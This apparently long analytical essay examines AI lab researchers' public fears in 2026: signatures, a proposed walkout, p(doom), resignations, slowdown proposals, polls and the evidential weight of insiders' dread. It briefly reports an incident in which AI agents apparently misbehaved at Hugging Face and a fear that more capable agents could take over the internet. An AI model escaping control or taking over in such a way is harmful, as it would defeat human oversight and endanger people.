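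Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped that people in China, the United States and the labs would see that the others also wanted to slow down. "That's when coordination becomes possible," he wrote. He is right if each company would rather slow down together than race, because each then needs only to trust that the others will do the same. But if a company would most like to keep going while its rivals slow down, knowing that they are worried gives it an opportunity. The companies then also need a way to check on one another and penalties for cheating, which is roughly what the signatories want governments to help develop.

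By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nolan (2026) gave a higher total the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It is hard to estimate the percentage of worried employees from these numbers, because Google has well over a hundred thousand employees, most of whom don't train AI models, and people who didn't sign may have disagreed, been on holiday or never seen the statement.

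Of the first day's signatories, 267, or about 24%, stayed anonymous. Fear of their current employers probably doesn't fully explain this, since Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and the chief scientist of Meta AI had all signed by name. Some may have worried about future employers, online abuse or their immigration status. Only 2% of the anonymous signatories (five of 267) left a comment, compared with 7% of those who gave their names (65 of 867).

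At Anthropic, social pressure may even have favoured signing. With the chief executive and several co-founders on the list, a new employee might have found staying off it more awkward than signing. Many signatures from one company could therefore partly reflect conformity, just as a university department's silence could.

The signatories also disagreed about a lot. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google thought a careless attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his own signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Their signatures made it common knowledge that many people at rival companies wanted the option of slowing down.

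Most of the 70 comments are about policy, and only three plainly describe the writer's own fear. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic was "personally quite scared of the pace of progress". An anonymous colleague of his wrote that society was unprepared for AI, "and that terrifies me". Several others used milder words. Swante Scholz of Google, who gave his name, worried that his company was contributing to a dangerous race. People writing for governments and newspapers have good reason to sound composed, so the comments probably understate how many signatories were afraid. The AI researcher David Krueger guessed that many of them felt "just a general sense of uneasiness" with a lot of causes.

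### A walkout that begins only if enough people join

Signing a statement requires little of most employees. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, describes a more demanding pledge. Researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if a minimum number of employees at each frontier lab made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or keep working but only on safety. The proposal leaves both numbers open and suggests first surveying lab employees on whether they would accept any version of the pledge.

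The proposal addresses a problem much like pluralistic ignorance. The public sees researchers continuing to build AI and may conclude that the people who know it best aren't very worried. The author suspects that some researchers continue because they feel powerless alone. Under the pledge, nobody has to go first. A website would keep the names secret until enough people had joined, but would publish a running count for each lab without naming the lab. Even if the walkout never happened, the counts would show how many people were willing to make a sacrifice.

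The inspiration was biologists' decision to stop working towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. AI researchers would find such a decision much harder. They could lose their jobs, and those in the United States on an H-1B work visa who did would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The organisers would need to check that people worked at a lab without their employer finding out, and the author sees no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Researchers at Chinese labs might face consequences worse than losing a job.

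Requiring enough people at every lab also lets the least willing lab block the walkout. If the threshold were 50 signatures per lab, and hundreds signed at six labs but only 40 at the seventh, nobody would walk out. Leaving out the Chinese labs would make the requirement easier to meet, but Western researchers might then refuse to join.

One reader objected that progress may depend more on computing power and other resources than on researchers. The author replied that a walkout would still slow the labs down, but conceded that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact. As AI takes over more of the research, a walkout by the people most worried about it would do less to slow it down.

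### Doom numbers, jokes and personal plans

Most people deal with their unease in less dramatic ways, such as exchanging estimates of how likely AI is to end humanity. The term for this estimate, p(doom), began as something of an inside joke on internet forums, and by 2023 it was a common conversation opener in the tech industry. Giving a number lets people raise the subject without sounding upset and quickly find out whether the other person takes it seriously. It also lets them avoid saying how they feel, since "about 15%" sounds much the same whether the speaker is calm or losing sleep.

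Dark humour serves a similar purpose. A popular cartoon shows a chatbot as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a small smiley-face mask. The monster stands for the strange system that training produces, and the mask for the friendly manner that developers add afterwards. People in AI safety also joke about the "Torment Nexus", an imaginary invention that a company proudly builds after reading a novel that warns against it. The popularity of such jokes is only anecdotal evidence of unease, because people also share them for fun.

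In June 2026, Luisa Rodriguez, a host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, told the self-improvement author Spencer Greenberg that some people in her field were wondering whether to delay having children or not have any, because the next few years might be the most important of their careers. The reason she gave was about work, but others may hesitate because they don't know what world a child would grow up in.

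Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes popular in effective altruism. Between about 60 and 110 people answered, depending on the question, and most were between 25 and 45. Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression, but the median respondent chose six psychological challenges from a list. Difficulty switching off from work was the most common, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%), and anxiety or worry (54%). Of those who answered, 52% said such problems at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

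These figures are a poor measure of dread about AI. They combine people who campaign against factory farming with people who study AI alignment, and people who are struggling may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Even with a random sample of this size, the 54% for anxiety could be off by around ten percentage points in either direction. Young people in competitive jobs also have such problems when they aren't thinking about extinction. In a 2020 survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers by the journal Nature, 51% had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. The questions differed, but the comparison suggests that long hours and insecure careers could explain much of the strain.

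Therapists see the problem closely, but only in people who seek help. Ivanov (2023), a psychotherapist who treats people in the field, describes patterns specific to this group that go beyond despair about AI in a short piece, *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*. A couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks told Rodriguez that some clients feel a high when they first take these ideas seriously, then settle into a constant low-level state of emergency in which they keep checking the news and can't slow down. Rodriguez had felt the high herself, because she thought she had learned something important and could help, and because she found the ideas as interesting as good science fiction. Greenberg thinks this is common, because special knowledge about the fate of the world is attractive and can give people a purpose and a community.

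Standard therapy needs some adjustment for these clients. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a therapist often asks an anxious person to weigh the evidence for a fear, such as the fear that a friend who hasn't replied no longer likes them. Greenberg considers this unhelpful for someone who has studied AI risk for years and concluded that the danger is real. He suggests asking instead whether constant alarm helps, since it prepares the body for sudden action and wears it out over time. Some people find support in peer groups, where they don't have to explain why they are worried about AI. But a group can add to the strain if its members admire whoever works hardest. Rodriguez admitted that she finds it hard to rest partly because she wants people to think she works hard.

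## How researchers' fears reach the public and how they are received

Researchers had been sharing their p(doom)s for years, mostly with one another. In September 2026 millions of other people learned of this, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the result as an online panic. Within about a week, lab employees' worries had reached the Senate and the White House.

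### A resignation and a reply

The first warnings that month came from OpenAI. On Sunday, September 6, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his essay *An Alien Mind*, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. In its other post that day, OpenAI said its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers worked themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Pachocki believed that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep going at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

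On Tuesday, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. The Wall Street Journal reported his resignation that evening, and the story rose to the top of its homepage.

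Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding by themselves to build such systems.

In an interview with TIME that appears in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said he left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and was not under control, not because of any single discovery. As evidence that progress was speeding up, he cited AI's recent results in mathematics. OpenAI had just resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. As evidence that progress was not under control, he cited the Hugging Face incident. He regretted his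 part in building the technology, and said it takes time "to fully internalize emotionally" that everything may well go wrong. Carlsmith had described a similar delay between accepting something intellectually and feeling it.

Within hours, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with his former colleague. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that although Anthropic was trying its best, "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable AIs, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

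Hubinger's number was not unusual in the field. In the AI Impacts survey three years earlier, 38% of respondents had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. But Axios points out that people in a lab may say 10% to mean they are enormously uncertain about something unprecedented, while other people hear a safety alarm. The public takes the number more literally. Researchers who mean that they have no idea could say so, but the public would hardly find it more reassuring to hear that they don't know whether a product will kill everyone.

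### Why this warning spread so far

More senior people had said much the same thing before Coxon. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements about AI safety since 2023. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that products had come before safety, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's letter drew about one million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days, although one person can account for several views and many viewers probably scrolled past.

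Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen because it was already angry about data centres, the huge buildings of computers that run AI. Polls had found majority opposition to them since early 2026, and by September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. Coxon also had support from people still working at Anthropic, which made it harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee.

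Chance may also have played a large part. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran describe an "availability cascade," in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so that others hear it more often. Lichtenberg stresses that this can happen to a true claim as easily as to a false one, so the hundred million views are no reason to think Coxon was more likely to be right than Sharma.

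### Amodei's call and the White House's refusal

Politicians of both American parties responded within two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, promised legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. On September 11, Bloomberg reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told employees the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's summary, *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

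That weekend Dario Amodei called for a slower pace himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) begins with his hopes for medicine and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But over the previous months he had become convinced that the labs needed to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because of what had happened at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly might be able to take over the entire internet.

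Amodei proposed slowing AI development, not halting the training of models. Under his proposal, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and their governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

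Altman and Elon Musk reacted favourably, but the White House did not. On the day of Coxon's resignation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." President Trump was open to some guardrails but told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

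Two weeks after the resignation, Bessent said that OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", was responsible for the Hugging Face incident. Yildirim (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*, takes this to mean that Bessent wants to hold companies liable. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had also blamed the company and not its models. This view is convenient for an administration that does not want to slow AI down, because a government can punish a careless company without asking the others to do anything.

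*The AI Tipping Point*, TIME's September 15 feature (Perrigo, 2026), described a "struggle to turn warnings into action". The warnings continued, and Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected video statements from current and former lab researchers. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether people would cure cancer, lose every job or all die.

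In October, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME, he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% and called for a pause now (Irving, 2026). He was "not claiming precision". The number reflects his view that researchers have not settled several of the most basic questions about AI safety and can't expect to do so before it is too late to change course. He was also less forgiving of the companies than Amodei was. He told Reuters that they exaggerate how much they depend on one another to slow down, and that their version of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot".

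### What Americans thought before and after

Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | What the pollster asked about | Too fast, or should slow down or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | January 23–26 | The pace of "the use of artificial intelligence" in the United States | 59% |
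| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | What US companies should do about the speed of AI research and development | 55% |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | Whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep their pace or go faster | 77% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | The pace at which AI technology is developing in the United States | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | Whether AI is "advancing too quickly or too slowly" | 71% |

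Fox News found its 59% more than seven months before Coxon resigned, so he and Hubinger can't have created the concern. They may have increased it, but these polls can't show whether they did, because none of the later ones repeats the January question. Wording seems to matter a lot. CBS News and Quinnipiac interviewed people about a week apart, but their results differ by 22 percentage points, far more than the margins of error can explain. Quinnipiac offered the option of stopping or slowing down until someone had evaluated the systems' safety, which sounds more reasonable than simply slowing down.

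The subject also appears to have become more partisan in the polls. In January, Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too quickly. In the three later polls with results by party, the gap was between 22 and 27 points, though the comparison is uncertain because the questions differed between polls. Trump's refusal to slow down, which Democrats then used against him in the midterm campaign, may have helped widen the gap. Even so, 59% of Republicans in the October poll thought AI was advancing too quickly.

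Like many researchers, the public has mixed feelings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports optimism about scientific advances but more pessimism overall. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

### Experiments with frightening messages

Unlike polls taken at different times, experiments can separate the effect of a warning from that of other news, because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the common criticism that talk about extinction draws attention away from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its present harms or about its benefits.

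The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it without reducing their concern about present harms, which was much higher to begin with. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that people have a fixed supply of worry. It is weaker evidence about Congress, where a committee that spends a month on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software. Reading a few headlines is also much milder than spending a week online while well-known researchers predict the end of the world.

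Research on health campaigns suggests how people respond to frightening warnings. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers and found that frightening messages moderately change people's attitudes and behaviour, and have a larger effect when they also describe something effective people can do. A smoker can quit, whereas someone who reads that AI may kill everyone within ten years can write to a senator, which may help but probably doesn't feel like much. So warnings about AI may be better at frightening people than at getting them to act.

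Some people may respond to researchers' fears with violence. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* describes a criminal complaint alleging that in April 2026 a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house and threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. The complaint doesn't show that researchers' warnings caused the attack. Anger about AI has other sources too: days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of a city councillor in Indianapolis and left a note opposing data centres. But a researcher who tells a hundred million people that named companies are gambling with their lives can't know how all of them will react.

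### Whether fear sells AI

When Hubinger posted, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion, and some people saw his post as calculated "fear marketing". On this view, it doesn't matter much whether an employee is sincere, because a company can hire people who are frightened, let them talk, and benefit when investors conclude that its AI must be very powerful.

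Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", though someone involved in a stunt would also deny it. The content of the warnings is better evidence that they are sincere. A company might advertise its product as dangerously powerful, but it would hardly add that it has no plan for controlling it. Axios reporters had also been talking privately to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly "spooked". Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that some of these fears are older than Anthropic.

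The company may still benefit, because a sincere warning can be good publicity and the employees who give it can't control how investors interpret it. But the marketing theory is much better at explaining why a company would tolerate or repeat such warnings than why its researchers believe them.

### Who gains from rules and from a slowdown

A related accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that suit it instead of rules that protect the public. Rules often have fixed costs, which large companies can pay more easily. If audits and paperwork cost $100 million a year, they take 0.5% of revenue at a company that brings in $20 billion and 50% at a start-up that brings in $200 million. A limit on the pace of progress would also suit whichever company is ahead. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, thinks that company is Anthropic.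 In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he observes that Anthropic was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion while its chief executive called for restraint.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training runs. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

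Other critics accuse AI companies of resisting regulation. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI rules. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reports that Brockman later withdrew his support after a backlash. The pledge is hard to reconcile with the accusation that the companies want regulation in order to crush their rivals. Both accusations can be true if a company welcomes rules it helped to write and fights the others, but in that case a warning from its chief executive is little guide to which rules it will accept.

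In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that Amodei is worried but notes that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place in banks. Karpf objects that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't, whereas a company can ignore an evaluator it has invited. This objection is a good reason to want a law instead of a promise, but it does little to justify ignoring the warning, since a rule that helps Anthropic might also prevent a catastrophe.

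### The charge of panic without evidence

In December 2026 the journalist Eoin Higgins wrote in *Hyster-AI* that fears of all-powerful AI escaping human control "aren't based in actual reality" (Higgins, 2026). He concedes that recursive self-improvement is concerning on the face of it, but calls the people who worry about it "doomers", meaning that their worry has gone "past the point of rational fear". Doomers are irrational by this definition, whatever the evidence, so applying the label to Hubinger doesn't show that it fits him.

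When the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz called Coxon's posts "sanctimonious doomer posting", he responded by telling TIME that one only has to look at what the chief executives say in public, since Altman and Amodei both signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. That shows the fear is common in the industry, though it could still be mistaken.

In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, makes a more substantial sceptical argument. He says that people have been using old models to write code for new ones for years, and that attempts to have AI train better AI have brought minor improvements without big creative leaps. Epoch AI's test, in which two models failed to match a recent human invention, supports him. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, answers that AI is doing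 more and more of the research and that the companies are now much closer to such leaps. He calls fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". The two mostly agree about what has happened so far, but disagree about whether AI that does more of the routine work will become able to have new ideas.

The sceptics are right that much of the alarm is hard to check. Even Axios, which urged readers to take the warnings seriously, called them vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". For example, the world surviving until 2036 would not disprove Hubinger's 10%. Amodei's fear about the internet is more useful because, by September 2027, independent testers should be able to tell whether AI agents have the abilities he described, even if nobody has let them loose.

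### What a warning costs the person who gives it

Anyone can claim to be afraid, so outsiders often look for signs that a frightened person has given something up. Coxon gave up his job and said he was leaving the industry. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also quit, and wrote in The Atlantic that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Resigning is fairly strong but imperfect evidence of sincerity, because it can also bring fame and a new career. Coxon, for example, hopes to work on telling the public what a future with AI will look like.

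Hubinger and Nanda kept their jobs but took a smaller risk by embarrassing their employers. Publishing a frightening post may take more courage at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Coxon said that people at Anthropic debated these dangers openly, while OpenAI was more guarded, partly because its staff often leaked to the press. Employees in the Palisade videos also complained that labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution.

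Companies risk the least when they only talk about the dangers of AI. Anthropic planned to tell investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies selling shares list every danger they can think of to avoid being sued later. Giving evaluators access is riskier, because they might find something embarrassing. OpenAI said in late September that it had held back a model more powerful than the ones it was selling, a decision that could be expensive if rivals don't do the same. But both OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models that month.

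When someone gives up something valuable, such as a salary, to issue a warning, that is evidence that they believe it. It is much weaker evidence that the warning is true, because people have given up far more than a salary for beliefs that turned out to be false.

### Whether insiders' dread is evidence

An outsider who accepts that Coxon, Hubinger and Nanda are sincere still has to decide how much their fear should count, which depends partly on whether they have seen something other people haven't. In September, OpenAI had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra, and its employees presumably knew what it could do before anyone else. Former employees also know how AI companies behave in private. The columnist John Thornhill, in The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), thinks the warnings deserve attention because a succession of former employees of three companies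 have said that those companies don't take safety seriously enough.

Working with an unreleased model teaches insiders what AI will probably be able to do in a few months, and perhaps how often it misbehaves. But nobody has worked with a superintelligence. Outsiders should therefore give insiders' dread more weight when judging how fast AI is improving and how well the labs control it than when estimating the chance of extinction.

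Coxon's reasons are also less secret than one might expect. Amodei gave much the same two reasons, faster progress and the Hugging Face incident. Both men had inside information about the pace of progress, but anyone could read about the incident and the mathematical results. If many frightened researchers rely on the same few facts, counting them as separate witnesses is misleading.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the labs won't be able to control their next models, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a researcher is twice as likely to be frightened if this is true as if it is false. Hearing from one frightened researcher should then double the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. If ten researchers were each frightened by separate evidence, the odds would double ten times to 1,024 to 9, or about 99%. But if all ten were frightened by the same incident report,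 and would all have reacted to it the same way, hearing from the other nine adds no evidence and the probability stays at about 18%.

Most real groups are somewhere in between, since ten people who read the same report carefully may at least catch one another's mistakes. For estimates such as p(doom), statisticians have a simple formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth:

n* = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

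Here n is the number of people and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they all make the same mistake. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred researchers provide about as much evidence as two independent ones, and adding a thousand more would not raise that equivalent above two. With a correlation of 0.1, the hundred are equivalent to about nine. The correlation among AI researchers is unknown, but people who read the same reports, eat lunch together and chose the same employer probably make many of the same errors.

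Fear can also spread among researchers because they treat one another's fear as evidence. Suppose each researcher in a lab has a private impression of the danger that is right two times out of three, and they speak one after another. The first two have frightening impressions and say so. The third has a reassuring one, but two impressions against one give her good reason to be frightened, so she joins them. Everyone after her is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. A hundred people may end up frightened, each reasoning sensibly, because of two impressions that could both be wrong. Calm can spread the same way, so the shared view of an unworried university department isn't independent evidence from each member either.

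Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned is hard to interpret because it fits three explanations. Senior people may know more, which would make their fear informative. They may also simply have been worried for longer, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that cared more about safety. And they probably own the most shares, so a critic who suspects marketing would expect them to talk about danger the most.

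A change of mind is more informative, particularly in someone who wasn't looking for danger. Coxon's case is interesting because he built capabilities for three years, while most researchers who had left with public warnings worked on safety. Employees of rival labs would be even more informative if they had become frightened after seeing different internal results, without comparing notes. So would evaluators with the access Amodei promised and no shares to sell. Both groups would also need permission to publish what alarmed them. If a researcher was calm until a particular test and can describe it, outsiders can examine the test themselves instead of relying on how frightened she is.
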